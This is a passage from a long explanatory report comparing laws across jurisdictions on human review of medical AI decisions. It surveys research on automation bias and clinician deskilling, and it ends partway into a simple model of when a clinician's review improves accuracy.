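The European Parliament's health committee voted on that revision on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote later that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and EU governments must still agree. After the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning has some basis. Laws in Section B are supposed to eventually adopt requirements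 matching Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. This would preserve the design rules in Article 14 but would not cover the hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers.

### How clinician review exempts American software

In the United States, federal law treats the possibility of review by a clinician as a reason to leave software unregulated. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules on medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must meet four criteria, including that it does not analyse medical images or signals, that it works with medical information such as a patient's records, and that it supports a health professional's decisions.

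The fourth criterion, reproduced in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, requires that professionals be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. For example, a program that suggests a blood thinner might qualify if it shows the doctor the test results and the guideline behind the suggestion. "Independently" here means that the doctor can check the software's reasons for herself, even if she has already seen its answer. The exemption does not depend on whether she does so.

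The exemption would not cover any of the three invented cases. The software for Ruth and Dennis analyses images, so it is a device however carefully a doctor reviews the output. Hanif's app advises a patient rather than a professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's current guidance deals only with software for professionals, so it does not help the makers of such apps either.

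The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it again on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software for time-critical decisions may now fail the fourth criterion, on the reasonable view that a doctor in a hurry cannot check a recommendation properly. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The FDA also now more clearly allows exempt software to offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options, which may be convenient but gives a doctor less prompting to consider alternatives.

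If software fails the test, its maker has to meet the FDA's rules for devices. The patient has no role in this process. The MHRA's treatment of note-taking tools has a similar weakness. Both regulators do less because they expect a clinician to check the software's output.

### State laws on care

American states have regulated what happens between clinicians and patients more directly. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, and to explain in each message how to contact a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

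If Hanif lived in Fresno and a clinic's generative AI had written his advice, he would know at once how to reach someone under AB 3030. On a Sunday evening, that may be more useful to him than a right to a formal review within a month. But the contact can be an employee with no clinical training, and the law does not require anyone to reconsider the advice. It also does not apply to a classifier that labels a mole and triggers a standard letter. A clinic that ignores the law risks action by the state's licensing authorities.

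Texas has two relevant laws. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis if they review every record it creates, following standards set by the state's medical board. They must also tell patients that they use it. Penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. Under HB 149, in force since January 2026, providers must disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the time treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Together, the laws make routine sign-off and disclosure compulsory. Discharging Dennis before anyone had read the software's output would be hard to reconcile with these rules, but they would not entitle Ruth to a second radiologist.

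Colorado came closest to a right that patients could invoke. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal against important adverse decisions in several fields, including health care, and have a human review them where technically feasible. But the Act exempted many AI recommendations from health care providers, as long as they were not high-risk and needed a clinician to act on them. Legislators postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law keeps human review of adverse decisions, as far as is commercially reasonable.

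### When an insurer refuses to pay

The best-known American laws on medical AI concern *coverage decisions*, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care, rather than clinical recommendations. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation usually has a doctor who has examined her and thinks she needs it, and the insurer saves money by refusing. Neither is true in Dennis's case, and he has no doctor's opinion to set against the software's.

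California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care as not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Regulators can fine insurers that break these rules. In Texas, SB 815 similarly bars those who review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to refuse treatment.

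California patients who have complained to their insurer can usually ask the state for a further review, called an *independent medical review*, in which doctors outside the insurance company examine the case. Their decision binds the insurer. The procedure is older than modern AI and applies whether or not software was involved, so patients do not have to prove that it was. It is a good model for a right to review, although it covers decisions about payment rather than diagnosis.

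These American laws require a clinician for refusals but let software approve requests alone. The skin cancer pathway in England works the other way round, with software alone able to discharge a patient. Having clinicians review every benign label would remove much of the time saved. But a mistaken all-clear, like a mistaken refusal, can leave a sick person untreated, and the American laws require a clinician for the decision that carries this risk.

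### Medicare's experiment

The US government is testing this kind of review in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use tools such as AI to screen doctors' requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud.

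If a 70-year-old woman in Ohio has back pain and her doctor wants to give her a spinal steroid injection, he can send a request to the reviewing company in advance. Software may approve it quickly, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with the reviewer.

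The patient is in a weaker position. She can appeal against a denied claim, but there is no claim until she has had the injection, and her doctor must first warn her that Medicare may not cover it. If she cannot afford to risk the bill, her right to appeal is of little use to her.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS tries to prevent this from encouraging wrongful refusals by auditing decisions, cutting the pay of inaccurate companies and taking back payments after successful appeals. Taking back payments this way depends on people appealing. If a company wrongly refused 100 requests and 10 patients appealed successfully, it would lose its payment for those 10 but could keep its payment for the other 90, unless a resubmission or an audit corrected those refusals.

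The programme started poorly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters from CMS to the companies. The letters show that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey company said it had since dealt with most causes of its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

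In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says that earlier records from the same lawsuit show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Many of these records are complaints from providers, who lose income when a company refuses a treatment. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But a survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two.

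The pilot has reduced the use of the treatments it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. The figures include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been steeper. The figures don't show how many of the treatments not given would have helped patients, because use falls whether a clinician correctly stops a useless injection or wrongly approves the software's refusal.

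WISeR's rules require a qualified person to review each refusal, but that person works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays for less. An NHS reviewer would not have that incentive, though a hospital with a long waiting list has other reasons to want a discharge upheld.

Jones Day warned in *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) of tension between the pilot and state limits on AI in decisions about medical necessity. But those limits may not help patients in the pilot, because state insurance laws generally do not govern traditional Medicare. In Texas, for example, SB 815 protects patients with state-regulated plans but probably not those on traditional Medicare.

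The pilot's future is uncertain. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a stopgap law that leaves it running until at least 11 December.

### Rights to refuse AI or challenge it

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates the country's doctors, has adopted a resolution on AI that addresses patients' rights much more directly (CFM, 2026). It was due to take effect in late August 2026. Doctors must tell patients when AI gives relevant support to their care, and record its use in the patient's notes. They must respect a patient's informed refusal of AI. Every diagnosis and prescription remains the doctor's decision, and doctors may not let AI communicate a diagnosis without human mediation.

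Under these rules, a doctor in São Paulo could not let software diagnose Dennis's mole and discharge him. Ruth could refuse AI before her X-ray, but the resolution does not guarantee her another radiologist or an equal place in the queue.

The resolution also deals with review after the event. The council defines contestability as the possibility of questioning and revising AI results, through the responsible professional or a formal appeal. Its statement of reasons adds that patients will always have the opportunity to question an AI recommendation or seek a second opinion. But the operative article on second opinions only preserves rights patients already have under other rules. It does not specify who must provide the opinion, how quickly, or whether the new doctor may see the AI's answer first.

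Doctors who break the rules face professional discipline, which gives the duties some force but is less effective against a company that sells an app directly to patients. Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* also questions the council's authority over the development and governance of AI.

Brazil's general data protection law gives people a weaker right. They can request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause that would have required a person to carry it out. An organisation could therefore use a second automated system for the review. Ploug and Holm would accept this for diagnosis if the second system were independent, but the law does not require independence.

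Since March 2024, South Korea's data protection law has let people reject a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a human make it again, unless it has a good reason not to. The right to refuse does not apply if the person consented to the processing, or if the processing was based on a contract or specific legislation, but the person can still ask for an explanation. A South Korean patient could therefore lose the right to refuse by signing a hospital consent form at the start, much as a clinician's sign-off removes the right to human intervention in England.

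### The treaty that the UK has signed

The UK signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The Council is separate from the EU, and the UK is a member. Countries that join the convention must ensure effective safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. They must also give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed, and a way to complain to the authorities. The official commentary gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard.

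The words "substantially informed" matter to Ruth because they could cover a radiologist's report based partly on an AI label, which English data protection law probably does not cover. But she would first have to show a significant effect on her human rights, and each country can choose its own safeguards.

A patient could not rely on the convention in an English court just because the UK has signed it. A treaty binds a country only after the country ratifies it, and English courts apply a treaty's terms directly only where Parliament has made them part of domestic law. The convention also has no court of its own to hear patients' complaints. Its main use is to campaigners, who can cite it when arguing for changes to UK law.

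### The laws compared

| Law or programme | Who must review | When | Can the patient trigger it? | What happens if it is not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent overseers chosen by the hospital, though not necessarily for each case | During use, from August 2028 for new medical devices | No | Fines, though member states decide how far public hospitals face them |
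| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody: the hospital explains the decision | After the decision, probably from December 2027 | Yes, for an explanation, if the system is listed in Annex III | Complaint to a regulator |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A human, not expressly a clinician | After a solely automated decision | Yes | Fines, complaint or court action |
| US exemption for decision support | Nobody: a professional must be able to check the basis | Before acting on the recommendation | No | The software counts as a medical device |
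| California SB 1120 (coverage) | A licensed doctor or other competent professional | Before the insurer refuses, delays or changes care | Not this review, but the patient can request an independent one after a refusal | Fines on the insurer |
| California AB 3030 (care) | Nobody, but a licensed professional's review removes the duty to label the message | Before the message goes out | The patient can contact a person, who need not reassess the case | Action by licensing authorities |
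| Texas SB 1188 (care) | The practitioner using the AI | When AI has created a record | No | Penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | A human, where commercially reasonable | After an adverse decision, from January 2027 | Yes | Enforcement by the state |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot (coverage) | A clinician working for the technology company | Before each refusal | The doctor can resubmit; the patient can appeal once Medicare has denied a claim | Lower pay or removal from the pilot |
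| Brazil's medical council rules | The treating doctor | Before any diagnosis or treatment decision | The patient can refuse AI or seek a second opinion | Professional discipline |
| South Korea's data protection law | A human, as one of several possible remedies | After a fully automated decision | Yes, unless the decision rested on consent, contract or specific legislation | Action by the data protection regulator |
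| Council of Europe convention | Each country decides | Before or after the decision | Only if national law provides for it | No remedy in an English court from signature alone |

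## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Most of the laws and policies described so far depend on a clinician noticing when an AI recommendation is wrong. Clinicians notice many errors. But in experiments they also accept wrong recommendations in cases they would have judged correctly without the software, and some doctors who have already given the right answer change it after seeing the AI's wrong one.

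Researchers divide these mistakes into two kinds. A clinician makes a *commission error* by acting on wrong advice, for example by prescribing antibiotics because software wrongly indicates pneumonia. An *omission error* happens when a clinician overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. Ruth's radiologist is mainly at risk of an omission error, since the software marked nothing on her X-ray.

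### How a wrong answer gets past a clinician

Suppose Ruth has a small tumour behind her heart and the software has labelled her X-ray normal. The radiologist sees the label before he has studied the image, so it becomes an *anchor*, a first answer that pulls later judgements towards it. When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure this pull by comparing a person's estimates before and after advice:

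weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist raises her estimate of the proportion of cancerous cells in a sample from 20% to 30% after seeing the software's figure of 40%, she has moved halfway towards that figure and the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancer cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did. Averaging the two is reasonable if both are good, but this software was highly accurate on only about half of the images. Even a moderate shift can matter, because one method of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample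 with at least 25% cancer cells. Raising a correct estimate of 20% to 30% would let an unsuitable sample through, and the test could miss a mutation.

Once the radiologist has an answer, he has less reason to search for evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of the risks of medical AI, describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, reportedly most often when the system classes a case as normal. Others keep looking but still miss the error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an article on software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, uses the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for cases where people open the information that would have exposed a mistake but still make it. A hospital log showing that the radiologist opened Ruth's image would therefore not prove that he assessed it properly.

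Time pressure probably adds to the problem, though the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The experts did not overturn correct estimates more often under the limit, but they relied more on the AI, and their errors were larger when it misled them. In some experiments outside medicine, people relied on automation less when time was short.

Careful checking also rarely finds an error when the software is reliable. If two in every 1,000 "normal" labels are wrong, a radiologist who reads 50 such images a day will see a wrong label about once every ten working days. On the other days, careful checking changes nothing. According to the article on prescribing, very accurate automation makes automation bias worse, so clinicians are less able to catch the failures that remain. Better software can therefore reduce the total number of errors while its users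 catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. The radiologist can accept the label with a click, but if he rejects it he may have to write down his reasons and arrange a CT scan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction required extra effort. The participants were not diagnosing patients. The social consequences of disagreeing are harder to measure, but a junior doctor who orders an unnecessary scan has to explain why.

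### Early experiments, and the hope that explanations would help

Doctors were following wrong computer advice long before today's AI. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on earlier decision support, including studies of *negative consultations*, in which a clinician changes a correct answer after bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the rates in that review ranged from 6% to 11%, close to the 7% in their own experiment. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from such systems raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

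These percentages can make the problem look smaller than it is. The 7% is a share of all the estimates that pathologists made with AI, but a negative consultation was possible only when the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. Among those cases, the rate must have been higher.

A better-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and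 20% correctly.

The radiologists did not also read the images without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. Some of the difference may therefore be because correct suggestions helped them. That probably does not explain all of it, since even inexperienced radiologists would be unlikely to rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly by themselves.

Inaccurate advice can also mislead doctors when they think it came from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever source they were given. If Ruth gets a second reading, the first radiologist's report could mislead the new reviewer as easily as the software's label.

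Many people hoped that explanations of AI advice would let clinicians spot when it was wrong. The American exemption for decision support described earlier depends on a similar idea, that a professional can check the basis of a recommendation. In 2022 and 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether explanations did this in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and other results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

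Without AI, 73% of the participants' diagnoses were correct. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, but predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11. Some participants also saw a picture that explained the prediction by highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most affected it. With the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the 2-point difference between the falls with and without explanations could be due to chance.

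A newer mammography experiment had a more encouraging result. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, less experienced radiologists made biased decisions in 41.7% of the altered cases when they saw only the rating, and in 20.0% when they also saw a *heatmap*, the kind of picture used in Jabbour's trial. Even with heatmaps, senior radiologists made wrong decisions in about one altered case in six.

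The two experiments' results may differ because of who took part. Radiologists are trained to judge whether a highlighted patch of breast tissue looks suspicious. Jabbour's participants were not radiologists, and they also had to weigh symptoms and laboratory results that the picture did not cover. Heatmaps do not always help specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a review of research on explanations, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. A heatmap can reveal that software relied on an irrelevant part of the image, but it is much less useful when the software relied on the right part and still reached the wrong conclusion.

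### When the software gives no warning

Omission errors matter most to Ruth, and the most relevant evidence comes from NHS staff. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

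The final test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) alone but 39% (five or six) with the software. With the software, readers' eyes also rested on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

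Wrong marks did less harm than cancers the software missed, where readers had no mark to examine and reject. On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the software had marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The software's scores may explain this, because a low score can reassure a reader who was already worried about that area. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did after seeing the software's marks, which had scores of 10 to 35 out of 100.

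This was a small pilot, and two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, whereas very few do in real screening. But each reader saw the same images with and without AI, so the difficulty of the cancers does not explain the fall.

An earlier eye-tracking experiment shows that the same change in attention can help. Jessie Gommers and colleagues asked 12 radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025), the radiologists spent more time on areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and they were more accurate overall. Looking less at the rest of the breast does no harm as long as the software has flagged the cancer.

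One possible remedy is for software to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, who again assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

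For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they were shown the wrong predictions, and to 55% when those predictions were withheld. Withholding them eliminated the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they had no AI.

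Before they started, these clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message, including that the AI might still have predicted that the patient had the condition. Some may have taken the message as reassurance anyway. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the diagnoses the AI displayed came more easily to mind. In either case, withholding one of the AI's predictions while showing the others had a different effect from having no AI.

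### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, give reasons in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive than a bare label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

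Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning, and the average was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

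These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger still, because only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped one group, and the trial cannot show whether the other group would have done better without it. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but not enough.

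In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way of making doctors more careful. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and everyone's advice contained three planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models had rated its advice. Their reasoning scores averaged 7.6 points higher than the other doctors', though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit may be small.

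That result is still notable, because the article on prescribing reports that training, prompts to verify and exposure to the software's failures had mostly achieved little. But the test may have been easy for the traffic light, because the researchers had written the errors themselves and the other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the light could then be green.

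Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using errors that a model made naturally. They built a system called CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own.

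In 48 of the experiment's 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. Those 17 are 35% of the 48 decisions, but 2.3% of all 736. The 35% measures how often doctors gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong, while the 2.3% also depends on how often the advice was wrong. Differences like this often make figures on automation bias from different experiments hard to compare.

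The citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without containing the fact that settles the question, so checking the sources may give a doctor false confidence.

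These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who were already half persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more generously. The doctors resisted CORA's wrong answers about two times in three. They had committed to an answer of their own before seeing CORA's, which many clinicians who use AI do not do.

Doctors and AI systems can also make the same mistake independently, and researchers who only count how often doctors agree with wrong advice will confuse this with automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could separate the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but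 the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140.

When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestions made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%), so seeing them accounts for at most a modest part of the 57%. The adjusted difference was 17 points, and the study was too small to rule out chance. One affiliation listed on the paper is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

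Hanif's case is closest to these simulated consultations. If the app gets his case wrong because his symptoms resemble ordinary indigestion, a doctor may make the same mistake, even without seeing the app's advice.

### Who is most easily misled?

Less experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice more often. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to accept a rating that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked. In Jabbour's experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and by 10 among doctors. That comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

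Less experienced clinicians also often gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A hospital that gives AI to its junior staff may therefore see their average results improve, even though they are the least able to reject its mistakes.

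Long experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI errors, as the NHS mammogram readers' results show. Experience may help more when the AI shows a wrong answer, which a specialist can compare with what she knows, than when it fails to give a warning.

Rosbach's pathologists relied less on AI if they had been confident in their unaided estimates, but those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreement with the software reassured them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians assessing children for autism were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with AI than without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with whether the AI was correct. If a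 reviewer tells Ruth that he is sure about her X-ray, his certainty may come partly from the label.

Familiarity with AI may help a little. In Jabbour's later experiment, clinicians who had used decision support before lost 9 points when the predictions were wrong, while those who had not lost 12. The experienced group was also older and included more doctors, so its advantage may have nothing to do with familiarity. Differences between specialties are even harder to judge, because radiologists, pathologists and family doctors have faced different tasks with different software.

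### From test cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments took place at a screen, where a mistake could not harm a patient, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this some support. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker among experts doing something close to their own job. But the NHS readers were also experts doing work close to their own job, so lack of motivation can't be the whole explanation.

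The planted errors also distort the results. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 30% of the main set of mammograms, and Qazi's doctors for half of their cases. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers Dratsch's experiment well designed but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. It is unclear whether the figures overstate or understate how well doctors catch errors in practice. A doctor who meets several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious of the software, whereas one who has seen none for a fortnight may stop checking. But clinicians in practice can also learn a product's weaknesses over months of use, examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

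Evidence from real patients is scarce and mostly concerns older technology. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infections, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the error in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm or anti-clotting drugs, which carry real risks.

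Electrocardiograms are easier to study than Ruth's X-ray because a specialist can reread the trace later and settle what it showed. If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a tumour on Ruth's X-ray, the hospital may not find out until she becomes ill. By then, it may be unable to tell whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the AI's label.

### Can clinicians lose the skill to check?

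Automation bias affects clinicians who have seen the AI's answer. Clinicians who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it, which would weaken even a review by someone who has not seen the AI's answer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at several endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. If the patients in the two periods were similar, doctors became less likely to find adenomas when working without AI.

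Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* quotes a comment published with the study that called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. That may be too strong, because the study was observational and something else that changed at the same time could account for part of the fall. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, both of which strongly affect the chance of finding an adenoma. But they could not adjust for other factors, such as how doctors chose which patients to examine without AI once they had it. The confidence interval is also wide, from a fall of 1.6 points to one of 10.5.

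A later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls its results "a reassuring signal". Both learning and deskilling are plausible, because a doctor using software that keeps pointing out small, flat growths could learn to recognise them or could come to wait for the highlight to appear.

It is also uncertain whether the Polish doctors lost skill or only tried less hard. One expert, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, suggested that people may put less effort into their own decisions once AI is introduced, but noted that AI still spots more cancers overall. A doctor who has grown less attentive might recover quickly when a patient asks for a careful second look, but one who has lost the skill would need practice first. A doctor who trained with AI from the start may never have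 had the skill.

Something similar could happen in skin cancer services. Where DERM works autonomously, dermatologists get less practice at picking out the rare dangerous mole among many harmless ones. Nobody has shown that this harms their judgement, but if Dennis asks for a review, he will need a dermatologist who can still spot a dangerous mole.

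## When does a clinician's review make the outcome better?

A clinician who reviews an AI recommendation can correct an error, but can also reject a right answer. The overall effect on patients depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers correct and how many of its right answers they reject. The experiments with planted mistakes showed that clinicians miss many of the software's errors, but even a reviewer who misses most of them can help patients if she rarely overturns a right answer.

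### The condition for a gain

Take a recommendation with only two possible answers, such as whether a mole is benign. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer wrongly overrides a right one. Without review, the share of wrong answers is e. With review, the wrong answers are the errors that the reviewer missed plus the right answers that the reviewer overturned:

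errors after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

This is smaller than e, so that review raises accuracy, only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers correct 40% of wrong recommendations and overturn 3% of right ones. Per 1,000 reviews, the results are:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors corrected | Errors made | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
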